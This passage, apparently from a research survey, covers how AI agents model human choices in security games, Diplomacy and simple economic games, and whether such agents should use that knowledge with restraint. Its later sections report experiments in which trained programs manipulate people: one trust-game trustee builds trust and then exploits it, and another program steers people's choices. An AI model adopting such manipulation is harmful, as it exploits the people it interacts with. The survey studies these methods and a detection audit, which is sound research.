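
The perfect-rationality defence makes every gate worth almost exactly 1 point to the attacker, but the gates' value to the defender ranges from 5.8 at gate 2 to −6 at gate 6. The standard theory assumes that an indifferent attacker will break the tie in the defender's favour, which here means attacking gate 2. Only 11% of participants did that, while 27%, the largest share, chose gate 8, which had no guard and guaranteed 1 point.

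The prospect-theory defence lost most of its points at gate 1. For a loss-averse attacker with the usual parameters, a 28% chance of losing 10 points outweighs a 72% chance of winning 9, so the defence guarded that gate only 28% of the time. The participants were more willing to take the risk. Gate 1 had the highest expected payoff of the eight gates, and 23% of participants chose it. The defender lost an average of 6.4 points per attack there.

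Gate 6 was the main weakness of the defences with a fixed margin. COBRA left it unguarded as too poor to attack, and the defender lost almost 0.9 points per game to the 14% of people who chose it. Across the defences that neglected this gate, about one person in ten still chose it. If a model predicts attacks on only a single gate, or a fixed set of gates, the defender has no reason to protect the others, and a few unexpected attacks can then cause large losses. Quantal response gives every gate some chance of an attack, so the defender guards against unlikely attacks in proportion to the damage they would do. It also left gate 8 unguarded, and 21% of people took the free point, but the defender lost only 1 point each time.

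The players' interests also overlap in this game, because both do better if the attacker chooses gate 2 than if the attacker makes the mistake of choosing gate 6. Under the quantal-response defence, an attack on gate 2 is worth 3.3 points to the attacker and 3.2 to the defender, while an attack on gate 6 is worth −0.8 and −3.9.

Prospect theory predicted choices poorly, even apart from the defences built on it. Across the 70 games, it predicted the wrong gate for about 71% of choices, compared with 67% for perfect rationality and 87.5% for random guessing among eight gates. Quantal response was also wrong 67% of the time, because the gate it rates most likely is always the one with the highest expected payoff, which is the gate perfect rationality predicts. But it better predicted how choices would spread over the other gates. On a measure of the distance between the predicted and actual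 shares of choices, where zero is perfect, quantal response scored 0.22 or 0.23 and perfect rationality scored 0.76.

Yang and colleagues did not test prospect-theory values with logit noise, so their results show more about the value of allowing for noise than about prospect theory. In the fairest comparison, between the two models without noise (71% against 67%), prospect theory did slightly worse than the theory it was meant to improve on.

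Participants also favoured the gate with the least protection, even when its expected payoff was unremarkable, which noise around expected payoffs could not explain. Yang and colleagues added a bonus for that gate to the model and tested the resulting defence on four new payoff structures with 80 people. The new defence did significantly better in the two structures where the defender stood to lose a lot if the least-guarded gate was attacked successfully. More than 10% of participants had attacked that gate under the ordinary quantal-response defences, and nobody did once it had more protection.

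### Defending without a model of the attacker

All of this depends on the model being roughly right. A defender who doubts it can use maximin, which ignores the attacker's psychology altogether. In the structure above, maximin gives the defender about −0.2 wherever the attack comes. This is safe, and better than the result of the prospect-theory defence, but it puts protection on gates that hardly anyone wants to attack.

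Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a less cautious method called MATCH. It starts from the attacker's best gate and limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker picks a different one. The limit is a fixed multiple, k, of what the attacker gives up by doing so:

$$\text{defender's extra loss} \le k \times \text{attacker's sacrifice}$$

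With k = 1, an attacker who gives up 2 points of expected payoff can lower the defender's payoff by at most 2 points, so a small mistake by the attacker can't cause the defender a large loss. Setting k to zero gives the same worst-case guarantee as maximin, and a very large k gives the defence that assumes a perfectly rational attacker.

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with the quantal-response defence in 104 payoff structures, using 363 Mechanical Turk participants. They kept k at 1 throughout. On the 100 new structures, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and significantly worse in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52. In 83 of the 100, a statistical test rejected the distribution of choices that quantal response had predicted. Even in the 17 where the test did not reject it, the quantal-response defence did significantly better than MATCH in only three.

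The precision might have been wrong, so they took 15 of the structures that MATCH had won and estimated a new precision for each from the participants' choices. They then tested both defences on 41 new people. MATCH still won eight and drew seven. The new estimates ranged from 0.01, which is almost random choice, to 1.39. So precision may not carry over, as Goeree and colleagues warned, even when the people come from the same pool and only the payoffs change.

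Nguyen, Pita and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games*, suspected that quantal response was right about the noise and wrong about the expected payoffs. People looking at eight gates with several numbers each may not multiply anything. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) kept the logit formula but replaced the expected payoff with a weighted sum of the numbers on the screen:

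$$\hat U_i = -9.85\,x_i + 0.37\,R_i + 0.15\,P_i$$

In the subjective-utility quantal response model, an extra 10 percentage points of guarding deters an attacker about as much as losing 2.7 points of reward. Its weights came from only 33 people playing ten games, yet the model passed a statistical test in 51 of 100 payoff structures, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response.

The defence based on subjective utility also reversed the result against MATCH, winning in 13 of 22 new structures, drawing in eight and losing in one. Nguyen and colleagues then improved MATCH by measuring the attacker's sacrifice in subjective utility and using the new model to choose k. Against this version, their defence won five, lost three and drew 14. So a robust defence can do almost as well, though this one also relied on the human model.

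Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a model fitted to online workers would also work against trained attackers. They recruited 27 current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit and kept the weights fitted to the online workers. The experts were somewhat closer to maximising expected payoff, with an estimated precision of 0.91 against 0.77 for the online workers. The model still beat the perfect-rationality defence in all 22 structures, 19 times significantly, but its lead over MATCH shrank to six wins and three losses. Its lead over MATCH was also smaller in a game with 24 gates and nine guards, at eight wins and three losses. In that game they could refit the weights on 388 choices, which improved the result to 11 wins and one loss.

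The weights don't look much like what prospect theory would predict. With three guards for eight gates, the average gate is guarded 37.5% of the time, so an attacker who maximised expected payoff would weight a point of reward about 1.7 times as heavily as a point of penalty. A loss-averse attacker would weight the penalty more heavily than the reward. The ratio of reward weight to penalty weight was about 2.5 for the online workers and about 1.5 for the experts, so neither group seems strongly loss-averse. However, when Yang and colleagues fitted prospect theory to their participants, they got a loss-aversion parameter of 2.2, close to the textbook value.

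In *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (Abbasi, Short and colleagues, 2015), 167 people collected stars from six metro stations while two officers patrolled. Subjective-utility models predicted their choices better than ordinary quantal response did, and adding a probability-weighting curve improved the predictions further. But the fitted curve had the opposite shape to the one in prospect theory, with people underweighting small probabilities and overweighting large ones. They also cared more about moving to a station with more stars than about moving to one with fewer. The lack of real losses may explain part of these results, since an officer's presence only stopped a player from collecting that station's stars. An agent that had taken its curve from the literature would still have adjusted its predictions in the wrong direction.

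### Predicting a partner

Prospect theory has produced its best results in settings where the person is more a partner than an opponent. Kwon and colleagues, whose model combines prospect-theory values with logit noise, asked 30 Mechanical Turk participants to imagine returning a rental car when a traffic light ahead turned yellow. Running a red light would bring a $500 ticket, while stopping would make them late and incur a fine. The questions varied the chance of a red light (5% or 95%), what participants were told about that chance, and how long they had to decide.

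Most people stopped in every version. When the light would turn red 95% of the time, stopping was the better choice on average, and prospect theory and ordinary quantal response predicted equally well. When the chance of red was 5%, accelerating was better, and ordinary quantal response could not predict that a majority would stop. Over all versions, the log of the divergence between predicted and actual choices averaged −5.7 for prospect theory and −3.3 for quantal response, where lower is better. In other questions, where one option was much better, participants chose it 93% of the time. A model of people's attitudes to risk is therefore most useful when the expected payoffs are close.

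A self-driving car that needs to turn left across such a driver's path is in a situation similar to the game of Chicken. However, this study only asked people what they would do and did not observe real turns.

In the second study, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Of 50 people who answered online, a large majority preferred the stable tower. The log divergence was −8.7 for prospect theory and −1.3 for quantal response, which could do no better than predict an even split. Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the same choices they had fitted them to, which favours the model with more parameters. They acknowledge that a robot with too little data could overfit.

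After ten practice rounds, ten people then built towers with the real robot. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used quantal response, it predicted they would choose the unstable tower and often reached for the cup the person wanted. When it used prospect theory, it finished sooner and moved its arm a shorter distance, and both differences were statistically significant. Participants also rated the robot as more efficient when it used prospect theory, but their preference for working with that version fell just short of significance.

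The robot did better because its model had been fitted to what people in this task preferred. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, prospect theory makes the same mistake as quantal response and predicts that people will prefer the unstable tower. It treats a 20% chance as about 26%, which makes the unstable tower worth 15.7 and the certain 20 points worth only 14.0. A model that simply counted earlier participants' towers might have done just as well as the fitted one.

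The cup study also lacks the conflict of interest found in a mixed-motive game. The robot's goal was for the person to succeed, so a better prediction helped both. In the security games, the defender used its predictions to limit the attacker's success.

### How well prospect theory describes people

The original evidence for prospect theory has held up well, despite the theory's poor showing in security games. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) repeated Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 experiments with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They organised the original 20 choices between two options into the same 13 contrasts as the 1979 study, each testing a prediction of expected utility theory. The results replicated for 94% of the items and for 12 of the 13 contrasts, although some effects were weaker than in 1979.

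This is strong evidence about the direction of people's choices, but a replication of this kind does not supply the parameter values an agent also needs. The meta-analyses described earlier disagree about one of those values, the size of loss aversion.

Researchers also dispute why people choose as they do. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, argues that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth. Participants put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 boxes containing 25 dollars and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid out its contents. In the "mirror" version, it paid the average of all the boxes, so this set was worth 22.50 dollars for certain. A mirror involves no risk, so any other valuation is an error.

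People made much the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries. In both, they overvalued sets with a few full boxes and undervalued sets with many, as if misjudging a probability. They also appeared loss-averse in mirrors that could not produce a loss at the values in question. Participants with the strongest distortions for lotteries tended to have the strongest for mirrors too. The main experiment had 184 participants. Oprea reports that the results held up with a simpler calculation, and with university participants who had more training and higher stakes.

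Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reply in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* that most participants were confused. Three quarters made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. The remaining quarter mostly valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance. Random answers tend to average near the middle of the price scale, which overvalues small chances and undervalues large ones, so carelessness alone can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts.

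Simonsohn (2025) recounts in *"Complexity" 2* that Oprea's rejoinder is that the critics' results depend on medians, which a small change in the data could overturn. In a shorter reply, Oprea also denies having rejected prospect theory. He points out that it has always been a description of behaviour, and that researchers have long been unsure what exactly it describes.

The critics have the better case on how far Oprea's results apply to earlier studies. People who answered every comprehension question correctly priced the mirrors properly, probably because they are good at arithmetic. If difficulty with the calculation were the whole explanation, they should also have priced the lotteries at their expected value, but most did not. Carelessness can't easily explain Ruggeri and colleagues' results either, because random answers to a choice between two options pull the shares towards an even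 split, which would hide most of these effects. The critics do agree that measurement error can produce the same pattern and that past experimenters paid too little attention to such error.

If an agent only has to predict choices, whether a distortion is a preference or a mistake may not matter, as long as it is stable. But if complexity causes part of the distortion, it will depend on how the game presents its payoffs, and parameters measured on simple lotteries may not carry over to a screen with eight gates.

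People also differ from one another. *Replications will not help*, a response to Ruggeri and colleagues' study, argues that a theory of risky choice must account for individual differences and that prospect theory does not. Most of the agents in these experiments avoided the problem by modelling a whole population. Nguyen and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to all their attackers because they had too few choices from each one.

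## Learning human play from data and staying close to it

The models in the previous section use a formula with a few parameters, which researchers fit to people's choices, but the fitted values often failed to carry over to new payoffs. Given enough records of people playing a game, a neural network can learn to predict their next move without such a formula, and can pick up habits that no theory describes. An agent can then plan around these predictions while keeping its own play close to them. Researchers at Meta developed this approach mainly on the board game Diplomacy, after agents trained only against themselves played badly with others.

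### Conventions that self-play cannot find

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of its 34 supply centres. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they can signal only through their moves. The seven scores add up to 100%, but any two players can gain together at the expense of the rest. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, note that players almost have to cooperate to win, although only one player can win.

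Suppose France and Germany can take a province only if one attacks and the other supports the attack. Either division of labour is an equilibrium. An agent that trains against copies of itself will settle on one of the two, but it can't tell from the payoffs which one people use. If it settles on the other one and then plays with a person, both countries will attack or both will offer support, and they will fail to take the province every time. More training against copies of itself only makes the agent play its half more reliably. A real game contains many such choices. If there were ten, each settled at random, the agent would match people's habits on all ten in about one training run in a thousand.

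Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue that self-play can fail with people even with infinite computing power and memory. For example, agents that learned to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English. The problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, where the minimax guarantee holds whichever equilibrium self-play finds.

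*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained from random play, with no human games. On each turn of a practice game, DORA computed an approximate equilibrium over a set of candidate moves. Its networks then learned to propose the equilibrium moves and predict the resulting scores. In a two-player version of Diplomacy with only France and Austria, DORA beat top human players, averaging 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. But a program trained specifically to beat DORA won about 86% of the time, so DORA's strategy was very strong but not minimax.

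In the seven-player game, an agent as good as the others should average 14.3%. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent that Gray's team had built from human games, scored 11%. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. Two DORAs from separate training runs, which differed only in their random seeds, each scored between 3% and 8% when playing alone against six copies of the other. The most likely explanation is that each run had settled on its own conventions, since lack of skill can't explain why each did badly against the other. No people took part in these seven-player games.

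### Why imitation alone is weak

SearchBot starts from a network that Gray and colleagues trained on 46,148 games from webdiplomacy.net, using only the moves of above-average players. Each turn, it computes an equilibrium among the moves to which the network gives high probability, and assumes that everyone will play like the network from the next turn on. In 116 anonymous games against people on the same site, its average score was 26.6%, and it ranked 17th of 901 players.

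The imitation network plays much worse without search. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) drew the seven players of each game at random from a pool of eight agents. The imitation network averaged 7.9%, and the same network with search averaged 31.3%. They describe a similar weakness in chess, where a network trained to copy players rated 1900 to 1999 plays below their level because it picks a likely move without planning ahead, as those players do.

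However, an agent that searches for the best move without restraint plays less like people and becomes worse at predicting them. DORA's top-ranked order for a unit matched the human player's only 29.1% of the time, compared with 37.8% for a version that started from human games and then trained by self-play.

### A price on unusual moves

Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, makes the agent pay for moving away from the imitation network. Let τ(a) be the probability that the network gives to action a, and Q(a) the payoff the agent expects from it. The agent chooses its own probabilities p(a) to maximise

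$$\sum_a p(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected payoff. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the agent plays exactly like the network and grows as the agent favours moves people seldom make. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for unusual play and is unrelated to the loss-aversion λ of prospect theory.

Adding a little probability to action a brings in Q(a) and costs λ(ln(p(a)/τ(a)) + 1). At the optimum this net gain must be the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could do better by shifting probability from one action to another. Solving for p(a) gives the choice rule

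$$p(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}$$

When λ is very large, the exponentials are all close to 1 and the agent copies the network. When λ is close to zero, even a small difference in payoff outweighs τ, and the agent picks the action with the highest Q. If τ gives every action the same probability, the rule becomes the logit formula for quantal response with a precision of 1/λ. So piKL extends quantal response, which had done well in the security games, by replacing the uniform distribution with one learned from human play.

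Take a French player who can support an ally or attack them. In this position, people support the ally nine times in ten. The agent expects a final score of 0.25 from supporting and 0.30 from attacking. The odds of attacking are then (0.1/0.9) × e^(0.05/λ), which gives:

| λ | Chance of attacking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.0001 | practically 100% |

At λ = 0.1, quantal response without the human data would put the chance of attacking at 62%.

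The expected payoffs depend on what the other players do, and piKL finds them by simulation. On each turn, the network proposes up to 30 likely moves for each of the seven players. The program draws one move for each player, calculates what each alternative would have earned against the others' moves, updates the averages Q(a), and recalculates everyone's probabilities by the rule above. It repeats this many times. In the early repetitions, the rule also contains a damping term that keeps the probabilities from changing sharply while the averages are still rough.

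With λ at 0.1, Jacob and colleagues' agent predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of it. With λ at 0.001, the agent scored about 5% more than search with no penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. A mild penalty improved both score and prediction, at least against programs that play like people. In chess, adding a restrained search to the imitation network raised its accuracy on 1900-rated players from 53.2% to 54.3%. The gain is small, but it suggests that a model trained on game records misses some of the ordinary planning people do.

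### Diplodocus and its human opponents

Diplodocus, the agent in Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 paper, uses different values of λ for other players and for itself. It models each of the others as having a λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, a range that allows for people of different skill. Its own λ is 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01 to make its openings more varied and human-looking. The values differ because predictions of people should resemble people, but the best reply to a person need not be the most human one. The other players don't know how the agent will play, so it makes sense to model them as expecting a fairly typical opponent.

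At 0.0001, the penalty has little effect. A move that people make a hundred times less often than another becomes just as likely if its expected score is only 0.0005 higher. The human data influence Diplodocus's own play mostly through its predictions of other players' moves, through the list of moves it considers, and as a tie-breaker.

Diplodocus's training follows DORA's, but uses the same calculation in place of the equilibrium search and keeps the imitation network fixed throughout. Diplodocus therefore learned what a position is worth if play continues in a human but competent way. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the method to Hanabi, a purely cooperative card game, and also keeps the imitation network fixed so that the agent doesn't drift from people's conventions.

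In the tournament, 62 people played 200 games, each with one agent and six people. The participants knew that every game included an agent but not which player it was. Bakhtin and colleagues paid them by the hour, to discourage collusion. Four agents played 50 games each:

| Agent | Other players during its training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
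| Diplodocus-Low | λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | The imitation network itself | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Copies of itself | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The margins are one standard error. The ranks cover the 39 people and four agents that played at least five games. They are based on a rating that corrects for opponents' strength.

DORA, which had beaten top players at the two-player version, was about average here. The gap between it and either Diplodocus is too large to be explained by chance. Three Diplomacy experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. One wrote that DORA misjudged what people were likely to do and did not allow for vindictiveness. As Turkey, it seemed to keep expecting Russia not to attack.

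The games with people show that a model of human play helps a great deal in Diplomacy, but they don't settle how much Diplodocus's refinements add over BRBot. BRBot also learned from human games, but it trained as a pure payoff maximiser against the imitation network. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that this makes an agent rely on blunders that the network makes more often than people do. Against a pool of other programs, Diplodocus scored 28–29% and BRBot 18%, but five of the eight programs in that pool used Diplodocus's own planning method, so the test favoured Diplodocus.

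The experts' opinions were more mixed than the scores. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. But one called Diplodocus-Low very weak, while the other two rated it the best of the four.

A simpler method is to start from human games and then let self-play run freely. In the same pool, an agent trained this way scored 15%, hardly more than DORA's 13%. Another scored 20% after its designers kept the moves it learned from being fed back into its practice games. Predictions of human moves got worse as free self-play went on, whereas Diplodocus-High kept its accuracy while its score rose. In earlier work by Bakhtin and colleagues, an agent that started from human games did better, scoring 36.3% against six SearchBots. Starting from human games therefore matters, but the effect fades unless something keeps the agent close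 to human play. None of the agents that went from human games to free self-play took part in the tournament, and the evidence on drift comes from simulations and recorded human games.

### Learned models of choice in simpler games

Diplomacy tests the whole agent at once, but other studies test only how well a learned model predicts people, using games that fit in a small matrix. For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 versions of two-player games with two actions each, including Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken. Each person played 20 different games against changing human opponents and saw no results until the end.

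Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network on people's choices and used it as a benchmark. On their "completeness" scale, random guessing scores 0% and the network 100%. Nash equilibrium scored 22%, while a model with one step of strategic reasoning, quantal-response noise and risk aversion scored 82%. Classical behavioural theory therefore captures most of what the network can predict in these games, and such a model is a reasonable choice for a designer with little data.

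Letting the noise differ from game to game closed most of the remaining gap. Accuracy reached 96% with a hybrid that kept the behavioural formula at two steps of reasoning but used networks to set the noise levels from the payoff matrix. Pita and colleagues had found that the precision fitted to security games varied widely with the payoffs. Zhu and colleagues show that such variation is partly predictable, because people respond less sharply to payoffs when the better action is hard to work out. In a second experiment with 500 new games and about 1,000 new participants, people also took longer and felt less sure of their choices in games that were complex by the model's measure, though the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

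Centaur is a more ambitious attempt, meant to predict people's choices in any experiment that can be written out as text. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made it by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. For participants held out from training, Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for specialised cognitive models, including prospect theory. It did better in all but one experiment. The comparison slightly favoured Centaur, which could read each person's earlier choices before predicting the next, while the cognitive models used a single set of parameters for everybody.

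There is less evidence on how well Centaur predicts behaviour in games. In four economic games, it predicted people's moves 64% of the time but an artificial player's only 35%, a pattern similar to that of human participants. Binz and colleagues say that the training data are still weighted heavily towards learning and individual decisions, and towards Western, educated participants. They plan to add more economic games.

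An agent that plans several moves ahead has to run its human model forward on the model's own predictions. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur does this badly. They give an example of how a good predictor can be a bad simulator. Someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and halfway through, the better machine becomes the worse one. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right nearly every time, but when simulating choices it will never switch. Some of Centaur's runs on this task also stayed with the old machine after the change. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people and did worse than a specialised model at both prediction and simulation.

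Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur, playing from its own earlier choices, earned about as much as people in another two-machine task and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues ran the same task and found that Centaur did not explore more when it had more choices left, as people do. The two teams measured different things, and a simulated player can match people's total winnings while making different choices.

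Other critics object to the step from prediction to explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out that nobody gave Centaur's text versions of the experiments to people, so there is no like-for-like comparison. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching behaviour is evidence of a humanlike mechanism. An agent's designer can mostly set this second objection aside, since a model can make useful forecasts without reasoning as people do. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Language-model agents built theories from fifty experiments run on Centaur in place of people, and these theories could carry over to ten human experiments, though those involved choices between pairs of options, not games.

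### Positions missing from the records

A learned model of human play is most reliable in situations people have already played, but an agent that uses the model tends to move away from them. When the agent searches for moves that beat the predicted human, it also ends up searching for positions where the prediction is wrong in its favour, even though the designer didn't intend this. The data contain few examples of how people respond to moves people rarely make. The problem is worse when an agent is trained to steer a learned human model.

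piKL limits the damage by mixing in some planning. In an unfamiliar position, the imitation network may have little idea what people would do and spread its probabilities widely. The choice rule then comes close to quantal response, and predicts that people will favour whatever serves their score. That is a sensible guess for a stalemate line that needs exact play. It is a poor one for a player who has just lost three provinces to a former ally and wants revenge, unless the network has learned about revenge from similar positions. So the method falls back on a theory of human motives just where the data run out, and the theory is payoff maximisation with noise.

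Better theories might help there. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) reports on BEAST-GB, which combines the behavioural theory BEAST with machine learning. It predicted decisions in unfamiliar experimental settings better than direct generalisation from the data did, and the theory was useful even where it predicted poorly by itself. Zhu and colleagues' hybrid likewise needed both the behavioural formula and the networks in order to be accurate as well as interpretable.

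Data on human play can have specific gaps. Every payoff in Zhu and colleagues' games was a gain of 1 to 50 points, with each point worth a cent, so the data don't show how people play when they could lose money. The games were played once, without feedback, which leaves out retaliation and trust built over time. Every game also had at least one equilibrium in fixed actions, which excludes contests like the heads-or-tails game, where each player tries to be unpredictable.

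Many settings have no records of human play. Nguyen and colleagues could fit their security-game model with data from a few dozen people, but SearchBot's network needed tens of thousands of games. A company that wants an agent to negotiate a new kind of contract may have only a few dozen examples, mostly of people dealing with people. Once the agent is in use, its counterparts will start to learn its habits, as Dürsch and colleagues' participants learned to exploit programs in forty rounds. The original records won't reflect this, because they describe people who had never met the agent.

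## The case for restraint in using knowledge of human choice

An agent that predicts people well can use its predictions for them or against them. Kwon and colleagues' robot modelled its partner's attitude to risk so that it could help build a tower, while the defenders in security games modelled attackers to make attacks less damaging. Human-like play, such as piKL's, doesn't guarantee good treatment either, since people betray each other in Diplomacy. The case for restraint starts with the agent's objective, which determines how it uses its model of people. A more accurate model makes the agent better at pursuing that objective, but doesn't make it more cooperative.

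In the ultimatum game, a proposer that knows more about responders' sense of fairness can end up making less fair offers. Suppose half of all responders have an envy weight α of 0.467 and reject anything below about 24% of the sum, while the other half have an α of 1 and reject anything below a third. A proposer that can't tell them apart does best by offering everybody a third and keeping 67%. If it learns each responder's α, it can offer the more tolerant half just over 24%, which raises its average share to about 71% and costs those responders 9% of the sum. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the new offer is worth almost nothing to them, only slightly more than rejecting it.

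### One human model, two objectives

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained two agents on the same human model and gave them different goals. They used a trust game with ten rounds. In each round an investor receives 20 units and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much of it to return. If the investor sends I and the trustee returns a fraction q of the tripled amount, they earn

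$$\text{investor: } 20 - I + 3qI, \qquad \text{trustee: } 3(1-q)I$$

The total is 20 + 2I, so the more the investor entrusts to the trustee, the more money the two can share. If the investor sends everything and the trustee returns half, each earns 30. If the trustee returns nothing, it earns 60 and the investor earns zero, but the investor will probably send less next time.

People played the investor and a program played the trustee. First, 232 people played with a trustee that chose its repayments at random, and they generally invested more after a larger repayment. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a small neural network with a memory of earlier rounds to these people's choices. They then trained two trustees against the network, rewarding one for its own earnings and the other for keeping the gap between the two players' total earnings small.

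Each trustee then played with new people and moved them towards its goal. The earnings maximiser, which faced 209 people, earned significantly more than the random trustee or the equal-earnings one. The equal-earnings trustee, which faced 155, left a significantly smaller gap in earnings than either of the others. Both did slightly worse with people than with the network.

The earnings maximiser first built trust with large repayments, up to 75% even when someone had sent very little. It then exploited that trust by cutting repayments sharply and returning nothing in the last round. The equal-earnings trustee also made large early repayments to people who invested little, but it later repaid people in proportion to what they sent, and they invested more as the game went on.

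The random trustee returned half on average, so it was easy to earn more than it did. Dezfouli and colleagues also didn't test a trustee trained without a human model, so we can't tell how much the model added. The experiment does show that one model can be used for opposite purposes.

Equality is also an imperfect measure of how well people are treated. If the investor sends 5 and gets nothing back, both players end with 15, but the investor would have had 20 by sending nothing.

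### Steering works less well on the wrong kind of player

In another of their experiments, people chose 100 times between two squares. Before each choice, a program decided whether each square would carry a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall, but it had been trained, against a network fitted to 484 earlier participants, to make people prefer one of them, the target. It did this mainly by assigning the other square's rewards to turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square. The 157 people who played against it chose the target square 70% of the time.

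Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second program in the same way to steer Q-learners, and then swapped the two. The figures are the shares of choices that went to the target square, where 50% means no effect:

| Program trained to steer | Against the model of people | Against the model of Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Q-learners | 58.1% | 73.8% |

The program tuned to people was about 80% less effective on Q-learners than on people, and the one tuned to Q-learners was about two thirds less effective on people than on Q-learners. These figures come from simulations, and no real person faced the program tuned to Q-learners. Still, they suggest that an agent trained only against other payoff maximisers would be bad at manipulating people. Giving it good data on human choice would remove that protection, although inaccurate models of people also do harm.

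A program can steer people without monitoring them. In a third experiment, people had to press a key for most signals and hold back for a rare one. A program that controlled only the order of the signals, and had no access to their responses, raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials.

CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, called for proper governance to prevent misuse of such methods, which would require some way to detect them. George, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Attractor Inversion*, propose an audit that uses networks with only four hidden units, small enough to analyse. The auditor fits a network to a user's record of choices and calculates where the user's preference would settle if an option kept giving no reward. Under a steering program, this resting point moved from −0.24, a slight preference one way, to 1.11, a strong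 preference the other way. The auditor flags users whose resting point has drifted outside the normal range.

To know the normal range, the auditor needs records of people nobody is steering. George and colleagues studied the two-option and signal tasks, where the natural range is fairly easy to establish. But in a bargaining game, people's behaviour also changes for ordinary reasons, such as a partner's broken promise. A person's resting point beforehand also predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60, which a manipulator could use to pick targets.

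### Honouring, correcting or asking

Even if a designer wants an agent to treat people well, the agent still has to decide how to handle their loss aversion, concern for fairness and distorted weighting of probabilities. It could respect these as preferences, correct them as mistakes, or ask the person.

Rejections of low offers make a good case for honouring a person's preferences. The responder knows the sum, knows that refusing leaves both players with nothing, and refuses anyway, so there is no difficult calculation to get wrong. If an assistant answering offers on this person's behalf "corrects" their dislike of unequal splits, it will accept $1 out of $10, and proposers who learn this will offer $1. If it instead honours an α of 1, it will reject anything under $4 in whole dollars, and proposers will learn to offer $4. Correcting the preference would cost the person money when proposers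 adapt in this way. But if a proposer always offers $1, honouring the preference costs the person a dollar each time.

A refusal may also matter to people outside the game. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that other people's values and norms shape many of a person's preferences. Some people want equality upheld for its own sake, and a responder who punishes a low offer may do so partly to help the next responder.

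But honouring every preference is also a problem because, as *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out, people sometimes want things that harm them, and sometimes want to see others fail painfully. Someone who gives up money to make a richer partner poorer may be defending a norm or may be spiteful, and Fehr and Schmidt's formula does not distinguish between the two.

Overweighted small risks are harder to classify. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, a 5% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 11%, and the modelled person will pay a little over $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, though the average loss is only $5. An agent that sells insurance and knows these parameters can make an average profit of about $3. If the buyer believes the risk is 11%, the agent should tell them that it is 5%. But in most of the experiments behind prospect theory, the experimenters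 had stated the odds. Someone who knows the risk is 5% and still pays $8 may be calculating poorly, as Oprea's work suggests, or buying peace of mind.

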